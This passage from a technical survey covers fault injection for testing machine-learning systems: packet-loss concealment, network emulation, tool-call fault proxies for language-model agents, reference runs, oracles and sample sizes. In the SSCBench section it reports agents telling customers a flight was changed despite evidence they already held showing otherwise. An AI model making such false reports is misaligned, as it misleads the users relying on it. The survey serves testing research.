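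Experiments with split models show how much the choice of fill values can matter. In a split model, a phone or camera runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting numbers, called features, to a server that runs the rest. Bragilevsky and Bajić (2021), in *Error Resilient Collaborative Intelligence via Low-Rank Tensor Completion*, tested two image classifiers this way on 1,000 images, with 100 random loss patterns for each. They compared filling the gaps with zeros to estimating the missing features from those that arrived.

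| Accuracy at 30% packet loss | No loss | Zeros | Best estimation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 58.1% | 15.7% | 53.6% |
| VGG16 | 56.2% | 52.6% | 53.4% |

Zero is often the correct fill for VGG16 because its features are sparse, with many already zero, but ResNet-34's features are not sparse. At 5% loss, filling with zeros lowers even ResNet-34's accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so a test at that rate would have made the choice of fill look unimportant.

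The best method for ResNet-34 was also slow. When Bragilevsky and Bajić limited it to the running time of the fastest method, it did no better than filling in zeros. The fastest method, which they had trained on the classifier's features, reached 41.2%. A concealment method therefore helps a live system only if it finishes before the deadline.

*Mobile-Cloud Inference for Collaborative Intelligence* (2023) found that filling each gap with a constant, the average value from a set of known examples, worked better than filling it with zero, which was the worst of its options. This requires no extra transmission because the server can store the averages in advance.

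Zeros do less harm if the model was trained with them. *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks* (2021) uses dropout, a common training method that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. The sender shuffles the features across packets, so that a lost packet leaves scattered zeros like those in training. The server divides the values that arrive by the fraction expected to arrive, which keeps their expected total unchanged. At 25% loss, it multiplies them by 1.33. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) also replaces lost values with zeros in both training and use, at loss rates up to 75%.

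A model trained on damaged inputs can perform worse when the network connection improves. Li, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *SoM-MTM*, trained several image-transmission systems with 20% to 70% packet loss. Three of the comparison systems produced worse pictures when loss fell below 20%. Training sets for such systems should therefore include intact inputs too.

### Concealment compared with masks

The main argument for concealment is that the model does not have to change. A model trained on complete data has not learned to handle gaps, and a good estimate of the missing values gives it input similar to its training data. Adding a mask usually requires changing the model's input and retraining it.

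The argument for a mask is that concealment discards the information about which values were filled in. A repeated reading of 4.2 metres is the same number as a measured one, but it is much weaker evidence of where the pedestrian is. Concealment alone therefore hides a known fault from the model. A mask marks the filled values, so the model can learn to rely less on them.

Concealment, or filling gaps before the data reach the model, is most justified when the model can't be changed. *Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training* (2026) compared three methods of filling gaps in energy data, using the same forecasting model, trained only on complete series. Forecasts based on the best method's output had 16% to 26% less error than those based on the other two. The comparison didn't include a forecaster trained to accept gaps.

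In *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed 20% to 70% of the readings from traffic and electricity data, then tested seven forecasting models with the gaps filled and with them left unfilled. On data from electricity transformers, filling the gaps raised the mean absolute error of all seven models, in one case from 0.324 to 0.386, but three improved slightly on mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight. On air-quality records with natural gaps, filling worsened both measures for every model tested.

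The results for Los Angeles road traffic were less clear. Filling reduced the mean absolute error of six of the seven models but increased the mean squared error of five of those six. It apparently improved typical forecasts and made the worst ones worse. Yang and colleagues had trained their filling method with only 10% of readings missing, so the comparison may understate how well concealment can work. *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach for Irregularly-Sampled Multivariate Time-Series Modeling* (2025) found a smaller difference. Its model, which doesn't fill gaps, performed about as well as the best alternatives, whose forecasting errors tended to rise with their errors in filling the gaps.

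The most direct test of masks used tables of data rather than time series. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets at random, then combined four filling methods with three predictive models, with and without a mask. The mask improved predictions even though random gaps carry no information about the answer, probably because it let the models distinguish measured values from filled-in ones. Better filling methods helped less with a mask, and they made almost no difference to the strongest model.

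Le Morvan and Varoquaux also discuss theoretical work on why a crude fill can be enough. If the software always inserts the same constant, a flexible model trained with that fill can learn to treat the constant as a code for "missing", so the fill also works as a mask. The model is less likely to recognise a sophisticated guess as a fill, because such a guess is designed to look like real data.

A mask can't restore what was lost. *t0* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model that receives gaps as zeros with a mask, measured the cost for that model and two others. The figures show how much forecast error rose when part of the history was missing:

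| Model | 50% missing, scattered | 50% missing, in blocks | 75% missing, scattered | 75% missing, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | 31% | 28% | 56% | 42% |
| Chronos-2 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 22% |
| TiRex | 32% | 17% | 50% | 36% |

*t0* found that, contrary to expectation, scattered gaps did more damage than blocks of missing data. Its model reads data in patches of 32 steps. If 10% of points are missing at random, about 97% of patches have at least one gap, whereas a block of the same total length leaves most patches complete.

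Li and colleagues found the opposite for images, where scattering the losses across the picture improved quality by about 1 decibel. Each packet in their system carries one patch, so scattering doesn't increase the number of damaged patches, and it leaves more intact neighbours around each gap. Using the mask to process received and missing patches differently added only about 0.1 decibels, but the version without this step still filled every gap with the same learned marker, so it could already detect the gaps.

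A system can also combine concealment and marking. Han and colleagues' speech system predicts a missing frame, adds a learned marker for how reliable the prediction is, and passes both to the later layers.

All of these methods depend on detecting the fault. *ResiComp* (2025), an image-compression system that replaces lost patches with a learned marker, assumes the receiver detects every loss promptly and accurately. Any such system would treat a frozen camera picture as received data.

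A mask of ones and zeros also can't show how old a value is. In one test, *t0* forecast German electricity prices using forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. Shifting those input forecasts by 16 hours roughly doubled the error, about the same increase as removing them. A shifted series has no gaps, so its mask would be all ones. To use the age of its data, a model needs that age as a separate input and training examples in which the age varies.

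The software can use words to mark a gap in a language model's input without changing the input format. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) compared leaving a missing number as "not a number", replacing it with "None", and interpolating it. The prompt could also state when each reading was taken.

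## How faults are injected into an input channel

Zhou and colleagues point out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for a tester to wait for in a working system. Fault injection deliberately introduces faults under controlled conditions to see how a system responds. The tester has to choose where in the input channel to inject a fault. Near the source, the real decoder and preprocessing software act on the fault, so the model receives roughly what it would in use. A tester who injects the fault just before the model knows exactly what the model receives, but has to guess what the earlier links would have done to the data.

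### Network emulation

Netem is a part of Linux that imitates a poor network by delaying, dropping, duplicating or reordering real packets, or changing their contents at a random position. The programs that send and receive the packets need no changes. The Linux manual's *tc-netem(8)* page lists several of the models described earlier, including independent loss, Gilbert–Elliott loss, and normal and long-tailed delays.

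The first number in the Gilbert–Elliott option is the probability of entering the bad state, though it is easy to misread as the loss rate. For the earlier example of 10% loss in bursts averaging five packets, a tester would enter four values in this order: 2.2% (probability of entering the bad state), 20% (probability of leaving it), 100% (loss rate in the bad state) and 0% (loss rate in the good state).

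Jitter in netem can also reorder packets. A tester who wants jitter without reordering has to replace netem's internal queue with one that preserves the order of arrival. The reordering option sends some packets immediately and delays the others, so it changes their order only if the delay is longer than the gap between packets. If the delay is 10 milliseconds and packets arrive 33 milliseconds apart, no packets change places, whatever reordering percentage the tester sets.

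For TCP, the Linux manual recommends putting netem on the receiver's incoming side. Linux limits how much data a TCP connection can have queued on the sending machine, so adding a delay there can change how the sender behaves.

Netem's random loss and delay settings are separate, so they don't reproduce the relationship between delay and loss in a congested router. Limiting the link's rate and queue length reproduces this relationship more closely. A tester can set a seed, the starting value for the random number generator, to repeat a sequence of losses. But if the sender transmits one extra packet, the same sequence affects different data from then on.

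Some researchers build a similar stage into their own software. *CALF* (2026), for example, puts a service between a learned controller and its environment to add delay, jitter and loss.

### Dropping packets is different from blanking frames

Chang and Fu (2022), in *Lost in Transmission*, streamed videos from a computer to itself over an emulated UDP link. They used H.264, a common video format that stores some frames, called keyframes, whole. Packet loss produced smeared colours and blocky patches that moved with the picture, probably because damage to a keyframe had spread to later frames. Low bandwidth cut off the ends of videos, and some videos became unreadable.

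Altering pictures after decoding is much easier. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) changed the camera image at each step of a driving simulator before passing it to the driving model. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) gave robots black or frozen camera images. These are reasonable ways to imitate a broken camera, but blanking frames is a poor imitation of packet loss.

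Suppose the delivery robot's encoder stores every 30th frame whole and builds each of the others on the frame before it, and that every frame takes 43 packets. In practice, whole frames would take more packets than the others. As before, 1% independent packet loss leaves about 35% of frames incomplete. If a tester blanks only those frames, the other 65% remain perfect.

In the actual stream, a frame is clean only if it and every frame back to the last keyframe arrived complete. The probability of a clean frame is 0.65 for the keyframe, 0.65² for the next frame, and so on, which averages about 6% over the 30 frames. Packet loss therefore damages about 94% of frames, though most of them still show part of the scene. Blanking affects far fewer frames but destroys each one completely, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on the other.

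Realistic damage also makes scoring harder. In Chang and Fu's tests of object tracking and segmentation, some frames were missing, so they had to match each surviving frame to the most similar original frame to find its correct answer. They could score only readable videos. In the segmentation test, in which models outlined moving objects, only one clip remained readable on every emulated link.

### Simulators, recordings and test rigs

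Testers of self-driving software often inject faults in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) places an injector between CARLA, an open driving simulator, and a neural network that drives the car. The injector alters each camera image from the simulator according to a fault model, then forwards it to the network. The network's steering command moves the car, which changes the next image. Because of this closed loop, one altered image can affect every later image.

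AVFI can also delay data, drop them or deliver them out of order. It creates a delay by pausing the network's output for a chosen number of frames, then either replaying the withheld commands or dropping them. The simulation runs at 15 frames per second, so a 30-frame delay lasts 2 seconds. This fault is in the network's output rather than its input channel, but because the simulation is a closed loop, it also changes the images the network receives next. AVFI can corrupt the network's weights and imitate hardware faults as well.

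Faults can be injected into real sensor recordings, which avoid the artificial look of rendered scenes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) releases 94 fault routines and demonstrates examples on recorded drives. Forty-one routines alter camera images, 27 alter data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and 26 alter radar scans. Each fault has four levels of severity, and the software labels every faulty frame with the type of fault, the affected part of the sensor and the severity. The routines imitate a fault's symptoms without simulating its physical cause. A recording also doesn't change with the model's output, so if a faulty picture would have made the car swerve, the next frame still shows it in its lane.

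A hardware-in-the-loop rig combines a simulated world with the computer that would run in the vehicle. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a rig in which a workstation runs the CARLA simulator and streams pictures over Ethernet to a small Nvidia computer, which processes up to six cameras at 10 frames per second and sends back control commands. The rig includes uneven processing times and other hardware effects that simulation alone can't fully capture, though the scenes are artificial. It delays camera data by altering their timestamps. If the delay exceeds what the perception software tolerates, the rig counts the frame as dropped, so setting a delay that long actually tests loss.

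Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write simulator scenarios that reproduce the effects of faults on the rig, which takes much less work than preparing each one by hand. Most of the resulting success rates were within 4 percentage points of those from hand-prepared tests. The exception was the most difficult condition, overtaking with 10% of frames dropped, where the car succeeded in 62% of the generated tests and 55% of the hand-prepared ones.

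### Stored datasets

The simplest method is to damage a file of test data before the model reads it. dpEmu, a tool by Nurminen and colleagues, does this for images, text, sound and time series. The tester describes the structure of the data as a tree, such as a series of images, each an array of pixels, and attaches filters that create the faults. In one example with handwritten digits, the first filter adds random noise to every pixel and the second replaces each pixel with "not a number" with a probability of 30%. dpEmu then preprocesses the data and runs every chosen model at every fault setting. It can train the models on clean or damaged data.

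Injecting faults artificially makes it easy to compare many models. Nurminen and colleagues tested four object detectors on 5,000 photographs with added blur, rain or snow, and the detectors ranked the same under all three. When they lowered the resolution by giving every pixel in a small square the value of one corner pixel, the ranking changed, and a detector that started third overtook the top two. They caution that the severity scales of different faults are hard to compare, so such tests can't easily show which fault is worst.

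Injecting faults into a file loses realism mainly in timing. Data don't arrive late, buffers don't run empty and decoders don't have to handle gaps unless the tester simulates these effects separately.

Some tools described as injecting data faults change the training data, so they don't show how a trained model handles damaged input. *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework* (Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson, 2023) presents one such tool, FIUL-Data, and applies it to models that predict how long a compound takes to pass through a laboratory instrument. One of the tool's two procedures removes training records in steps of 10%, retrains the model each time and tests it on unchanged data. The other removes records of one class of compound. Both measure how much training data a model needs.

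### Proxies on tool calls

For language-model agents, researchers usually inject faults between the agent and its tools. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses a wrapper that randomly decides at each call whether to inject a fault. For faults that a retry can fix, such as a timeout, the wrapper returns an error without running the tool. For others, such as an outdated result, it runs the tool and alters the reply. Faults are independent from one call to the next, as in the simplest packet-loss model. If 20% of calls fail, a retry has an 80% chance of avoiding another fault, which makes retrying look more effective than it would be during a real outage.

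MCP-Injector, built by Iannillo and colleagues, adds persistence. It sits between an agent and a tool server that communicate through MCP. It acts as the server to the agent and as the agent to the server, so neither needs changes. Each call goes through four steps.

1. **Observe.** The injector reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context of the call. For example, the agent may be asking a weather tool for the temperature in Lisbon.
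2. **Decide.** If no earlier fault is still active, the injector randomly selects one of 18 combinations of six fault operators and three kinds of persistence.
3. **Act.** For a content error, it forwards the call to the real server and alters the reply. For an error message or a missing reply, it doesn't contact the server.
4. **Record.** It writes the event to a log.

| Operator | What the agent receives | Share of selections |
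|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | A reply in which each word has an 8% chance of a small change to one character | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | A reply in which each word has a 35% chance of replacement by a random value of the same type | 13.7% |
| Invalid output | A value of the wrong type, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | An error message | 71.2% |
| Delayed response | The reply after an added 30 seconds | 1.5% |
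| Silent drop | Nothing, while the call hangs indefinitely | 8.2% |

A seventh operator, the null injector, passes everything through unchanged.

Iannillo and colleagues chose the intensities by hand to keep the operators distinct. If the injector replaced nearly every word, the reply would often fail to parse and so be equivalent to an invalid output. The connection times out after 60 seconds, so a delay much longer than 30 seconds could look the same as a missing reply.

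A permanent fault affects every later call that matches its scope. In the experiments, every fault applied to all tools, so an agent that was assigned a permanent error had no working tools for the rest of the task. This resembles the failure of a whole server more than that of a single tool. A transient fault affects one call. An intermittent fault, once selected, stays in place for about four calls on average, and each of those calls has a small chance of triggering it.

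The random decisions come from a seeded generator, so they repeat as long as the agent makes the same calls. But a language model may make different calls in two runs of the same task, and the faults will then differ.

When MCP-Injector returns an error or drops a call, the real tool never runs. This leaves out an important case, where a tool may finish an action before its reply is lost, so that a retry books a second flight, for example. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built an injector for this case. It drops or delays the response after the tool has changed a record, and a separate log on the tool's side shows how many times the change was made.

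### Calibrating faults from bug reports

Faults are often chosen more for convenience than on the basis of data. Yu and colleagues found that designers of injection tools take too little account of studies of actual failures. Iannillo and colleagues tried to address this with MCP-Injector. They collected discussions of bugs and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers. After filtering, they had 57,240 threads, which a language model sorted by type of failure and persistence. As a check, two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence, where 1 is perfect.

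Most threads described no failure. Of the 13,824 with a usable classification, 91.3% (12,616) described permanent faults, 8.0% described intermittent faults, and 0.75% described transient ones. The injector selects each combination in proportion to its count. For example, permanent error messages account for 9,075 threads, so the injector selects one with probability 9,075/13,824, or 65.6%.

These figures describe what people report, which can differ greatly from what agents encounter. Suppose a tool has 1,000 brief timeouts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reported, and one permanent bug that somebody is certain to report. The repository will contain about one report of each kind, although timeouts were 1,000 times as common. A developer can reproduce a permanent bug and has to fix it to continue working, whereas a timeout often disappears on a second attempt. Plausible wrong answers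 are probably under-reported too, because users may not notice them.

Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the result a stress profile. They compare it to a study of 520 software faults in space missions, in which 61.4% were the kind that recurs reliably. The comparison supports the view that lasting faults are common, but not the 91.3% figure. The profile is best suited to testing what an agent does when tools stay broken, and it can't predict how often an agent will fail in use.

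The profile also tests intermittent faults very little because of how the injector applies it. The original design switched between faulty and working periods, and the reports implied that a delay fault should be active on 24.5% of calls. In the released software, a call has only a 9.75% chance of a delay while that fault is selected, and the chances for other intermittent faults are lower. Intermittent and transient faults together made up 9 of the 1,905 faults in the main experiment.

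### What makes an injection valid

The injector can affect the results, so control runs should pass through it with the faults switched off. In their control runs, Zhou and colleagues sent messages between agents through the same software without altering them. Iannillo and colleagues compared runs without a proxy to runs through a proxy that injected no faults. They found no significant difference in scores after correcting for multiple comparisons, but couldn't rule out a small effect in one configuration. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each call.

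The same precaution helps with video. Chang and Fu saw visible damage in one object-tracking dataset even after streaming it over a clean link, so they used those clean-link videos as the baseline instead of the original files. Otherwise they would have blamed the poor network for damage that streaming had caused on its own.

The tester also needs a log of every injected fault, because the faults that occur can differ from those planned. Permanent incorrect outputs made up 12.5% of MCP-Injector's selection weights but 28.9% of the faults it injected. Agents kept calling tools that appeared to work, and every call added another fault. Gupta counts the faults encountered in tests of individual fault types, but the count doesn't show how often agents received altered data because it includes only explicit errors.

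An injected fault may not reach the model, even if it is logged. Exposure is whether, and how often, the fault reaches the model during a run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) scheduled one fault in each test run. Timeouts occurred in 99% of the runs where they were scheduled, but removing a particular tool took effect in only 71%, because in the others the agent never called the tool after the fault was due. Counting runs in which the scheduled fault never took effect would have made the agents look more robust, so Kraishan excluded them. This left 1,694 of 1,920 runs, including those with no planned fault.

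Excluding runs that received no faults can introduce a different bias, because the agent's behaviour partly determines whether it encounters a fault. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs scheduled for faults had none, and in 29 of those the agent made no tool calls. These runs are not a random sample, so it is safest to report results both with and without them.

A check that the fault reached the model should compare the data before and after injection, at the point where the model receives them. Zhou and colleagues compared the original message with the delivered one, or checked the delivery record if nothing had arrived. Xu initially had no direct record of whether each response had been lost or delayed, so 500 test runs on each of two computer systems had to stay "unknown". Xu then ran a further set with receipts from the injector. Sending a receipt during a fault may change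 the timing, which is another reason to use the same recording software in control runs.

Every system in a comparison should face the same fault schedule. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) used matched schedules to compare ways of recovering from tool failures. If each method had received new random faults, one might have done best because its faults were easier.

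For a fixed video, the same seed can damage the same frames for every model. Agents are harder to compare because they choose how many calls to make. In the MCP-Injector experiment, one agent framework averaged 8.6 faults per run, while the other two averaged 2.3 and 1.8 with the same fault profile. Kraishan limited this problem by injecting only one fault per run, but timeouts typically came at the second step and missing tools at the fifth, so a difference between their effects could partly reflect their timing.

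Xu recorded the language models' tool requests in advance and replayed the same requests for every version of the software around the models. This kept variation in the requests from affecting the comparison between versions, but it can't show how a language model would respond to the fault.

### Faults inside the model

Another group of injectors corrupts a neural network's internal calculations. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) does this for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that represents a model as a graph of operations such as additions and multiplications. It copies the graph and, in the copy, can set any operation's output to zero, replace it with a random value or flip one of its bits. It then compares the final result with that of a fault-free run. Chen and colleagues assume that the inputs are correct, because they study faults that arise during the calculation.

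A bit flip can cause a much larger error inside a network than in its input. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit pixel changes its brightness by at most 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. Inside the network, where numbers often use a 32-bit floating-point format, flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A model's tolerance of bit flips in its calculations is therefore poor evidence of its tolerance of corrupted images.

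## How testing a learned model differs from testing conventional software

Engineers were injecting faults into conventional software long before machine learning became common. The tester usually records the result of a fault-free reference run, or "golden run", then repeats the run with the same input and one injected fault. The tester treats any difference between the two as the fault's effect. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (Winter, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a detailed version that records every instruction and its value, then compares the two records line by line.

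The procedure works if fault-free runs are identical. In *BitIR*, Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026) confirmed that eight programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs) gave the same output, bit for bit, on repeated fault-free runs. They then flipped single bits in the programs' calculations. When they repeated 2,400 of these flips, only 1.42% had a different outcome, so one run per fault was enough.

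### Where the reference run fails

The procedure can fail even for conventional software. Many programs run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at once, and the order in which they take turns can change from run to run. Winter and colleagues repeatedly ran five such programs with the same input and no faults, and the records of the runs differed in 10% of their lines on average. A tester following the standard procedure would attribute such differences to the injected fault. *Fault Injection Analytics* (2020) describes the same uncertainty in systems spread over several computers.

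Winter and colleagues replaced the single reference run with properties that held in every one of several fault-free runs. For a sorting program, one property is that the output is in ascending order. The set of properties stopped changing within five runs. Between 10% and 97% of faulty runs broke at least one property, depending on the program and the fault, so the method misses most faults in some programs.

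### Two meanings of "stochastic"

People call learned models stochastic either because their output can vary for the same input or because they are correct only some of the time, and these two properties affect testing differently. A trained image classifier with fixed weights is normally deterministic, meaning that it gives the same pixels the same label every time. But it may still mislabel 10% of pictures, and nobody can tell from its design which ones.

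Testers can detect changes in a classifier's output by comparing it with the output of a reference run, as Chen and colleagues do in TensorFI. However, a changed label isn't always a new mistake. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clear pictures correctly, and blurring the pictures makes 60 correct labels wrong and 30 wrong labels correct. At least 90 labels have changed, but accuracy has fallen by only 3 percentage points.

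Testing the same blurred picture again would add no information, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of pictures and faults. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) tests a sample of the possible bit flips inside a network to estimate how often they cause failures. Its confidence levels and error margins reflect the uncertainty from sampling the flips, not variation between repeated runs.

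A language model's output varies because the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that these picks come from a pseudo-random number generator. A run is therefore reproducible if the tester fixes the generator's state, the weights, the context, the method of picking tokens and the numerical details of the computation. This is rarely possible for a deployed agent, because web pages can change and tool calls can time out even when the generator's state is fixed. One different token can also lead to a different tool call, and then to a different series of actions.

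Many testers set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains why the output can still vary. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the sum because computers round each result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. These differences change the chosen token only when the top two scores are nearly equal, which is more likely to happen at least once in a long answer. At temperatures above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

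Timing adds randomness to tests of both learned models and conventional software. In the earlier receive-buffer example, 16% of frames missed a 120-millisecond deadline, and different frames miss it in each run. A given frame has about a 27% chance of arriving in time in only one of two runs, so about 71% of four-frame groups would differ between the runs with no injected fault. A deterministic video classifier would produce different outputs because it had received different inputs. The tester can prevent this by recording which frames arrived in time and replaying the same pattern.

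| | Single-threaded program | Fixed classifier | Agent with sampled output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, run again | Same output | Same output, apart from rounding | Often different actions, sometimes a different outcome |
| Likely cause of a different output after a fault | The fault | The fault, though the change may be an improvement | The fault or chance |
| What the tester needs to vary or repeat | Faults and inputs | Faults and inputs | Faults and inputs, with several runs of each task |

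In one agent experiment, fault-free runs agreed with each other only 63.3% of the time, so the standard procedure would report an effect in more than a third of runs even if the injected fault did nothing.

Removing the randomness for the test only partly solves the problem. When Winter and colleagues ran programs with one thread instead of many, the same types of fault caused different proportions of crashes and wrong results. An agent tested at temperature zero may likewise respond to faults differently than it does in normal use.

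Using the same seed for the faulty and fault-free runs doesn't isolate the fault's effect. A faulty tool result changes the model's probabilities, so the same random numbers can select different tokens from then on. A harmless change in wording could do the same. One solution is a placebo run, in which the tester makes a harmless change where the fault would occur. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, used placebo runs to judge an intervention meant to rescue failing runs.

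### Deciding which outputs are correct

A tester also needs a way to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, which software engineers call an oracle. The difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. For a conventional program, the reference output can be the oracle. Dunlavy and colleagues required an exact match for some programs and allowed differences of up to 0.00001 for others.

People often train a model because they can't write down rules for the correct output. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, studied this problem in programs that fit statistical models to data. They took 17 partial checks from a textbook, such as whether a model can recover the known values used to generate artificial data. In theory, random sampling could make 14 of them give different verdicts on the same model, but in tests on 59 models, the vast majority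 of verdicts were stable.

Labelled test data usually provide the correct answers for a classifier, but a fault in the input can make the correct answer unclear. If the only pedestrian was in the missing half of a picture, the tester has to decide whether the correct output is "pedestrian" or "unable to tell". An agent that reports yesterday's price from a stale tool result has read its input accurately but given the user a wrong answer. The tester should decide in advance whether to compare outputs with the real world or with the data the system received.

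For agents, the timing of contrary evidence also matters. In one *SSCBench* test (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a tool blocked a change to a flight reservation but reported success. An agent might tell the customer that the flight had changed before looking up the unchanged reservation, or it might look up the reservation first and still make the false claim. The customer gets the same wrong answer, but only in the second case did the agent disregard evidence it already had. Across 1,191 faulty runs, He and colleagues found 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. Only 17 of these runs included that evidence before the agent first used the affected information.

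A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. It lets testers check a model without knowing the correct answer. For example, making a street picture slightly darker shouldn't change a car's steering much. Gupta applies the idea to agents by comparing end states instead of text. However a user phrases a request to book a flight, the result should be a confirmed reservation for the right passenger. In Gupta's tests of one model, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests included rewording, irrelevant details and corrections. Each figure comes from 160 runs covering only 20 tasks, which are less informative than runs of 160 different tasks.

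Metamorphic relations work well for faults that should not change the output, such as a duplicate message or a short delay while the scene is still. They are less useful when a fault destroys information, because even a correct model's output may then change. They can also miss errors that affect both outputs. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian passes the test because it gives the same output for the normal and darkened pictures.

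### Crashes and silent errors

In the six conventional programs that Winter and colleagues tested, on average 73% of the faults that took effect did not visibly change the final output, 22% caused a crash or a hang, and 5% caused a wrong output without a crash. They could not measure these silent errors in two of the programs, which returned only a success or failure message. The results partly support the first half of the common view that conventional programs fail visibly and learned models fail silently.

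Dunlavy and colleagues found many more silent errors when they tested eight programs on GPUs from three manufacturers. In 18 of the 24 combinations of program and GPU, silent wrong results were more common than crashes and hangs combined. The same bit flip had the same kind of outcome on all three GPUs in only 10.4% of cases. In a program that rotates a matrix, 79.1% of flips affecting memory addresses stopped the program on Nvidia's GPU, but about 94% on Intel's and about 95% on AMD's gave a wrong result without stopping it.

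The effect of a damaged value depends largely on how the program uses it. If the value is a memory address, it may point outside the permitted area, and the system may stop the program. A damaged number in a sum just gives the program a different total, and a neural network consists almost entirely of arithmetic like this.

These experiments damaged calculations, but much the same applies to inputs. A conventional program that averages temperatures will accept a stale reading without reporting an error. Its developer can at least add a simple check, such as rejecting outdoor readings above 60 degrees. It is much harder to write a rule that separates every plausible street picture from every implausible one. The software around a model can still stop with an error, for example when an array has the wrong shape.

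### Gradual decline and retries

A model's accuracy often falls gradually as faults become more frequent. Split-model tests by Bragilevsky and Bajić showed that a classifier can do well at 5% packet loss and badly at 30%. A tester therefore needs to try several fault rates and decide beforehand how large a drop in accuracy the application can tolerate. Conventional software can also degrade gradually, but often in speed rather than correctness, as when packet loss slows a file transfer over TCP.

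Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task completes a given task twice in a row 81% of the time. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth also averages 90%, but it completes 90% of the tasks twice in a row. Gupta therefore reports the share of tasks completed in every repeated run.

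Repeating a calculation without requesting the data again can clear a transient hardware fault, as Chen and colleagues assume. But if the input itself is damaged, a fixed classifier will give the same answer every time, while a language model that samples its output may give a different one. If the language model answers correctly 60% of the time despite a garbled tool result, at least one of three independent attempts will be correct 93.6% of the time. The system benefits only if it can recognise the correct attempt, and it has no reason to retry if the fault is silent.

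Retries can also mislead testers. Programmers often rerun a "flaky" test, one that sometimes fails for no apparent reason, and accept the result if it passes. An agent that succeeds half the time would pass at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time.

### Confidence intervals and inconclusive results

Before injecting faults, a tester can split fault-free runs into two groups and compare them as though one group had received faults. Any difference between them is due to chance. If the faulty runs later differ from the fault-free runs by a similar amount, the test gives little evidence that the fault had an effect.

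A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required success rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The table shows the results for a required rate of 85%.

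| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% | Fail |

If a test could only pass or fail, the tester would have to choose one for the 45 successes in 50 runs, even though the true success rate could easily be above or below 85%.

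Small tests are often inconclusive. Gupta reports that the most damaging type of fault was rate limits, which make a tool refuse requests that come too often. The success rate under rate limits was 2.5 percentage points lower than under a mixture of faults, but each type had only 80 runs, so the difference amounts to two runs.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of fault-free runs, and the tester wants to know whether a fault lowers this to 80%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a fall when there is none, and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real fall to 80% (90% power). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 1.282. If the fault-free rate is already known, the number of faulty runs needed is

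n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 101

Usually the tester has to estimate both rates. Bhardwaj's formula then gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 214

The test needs about 214 runs in each group, or 428 in total. The lower figure of 101 is valid only if the fault-free rate comes from a very large number of runs. Fifty would not be enough, because the confidence interval for 45 successes in 50 runs is wider than the fall the tester is looking for. Smaller falls require far more runs. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 362 runs against a known rate, or 745 per group if both rates are estimates.

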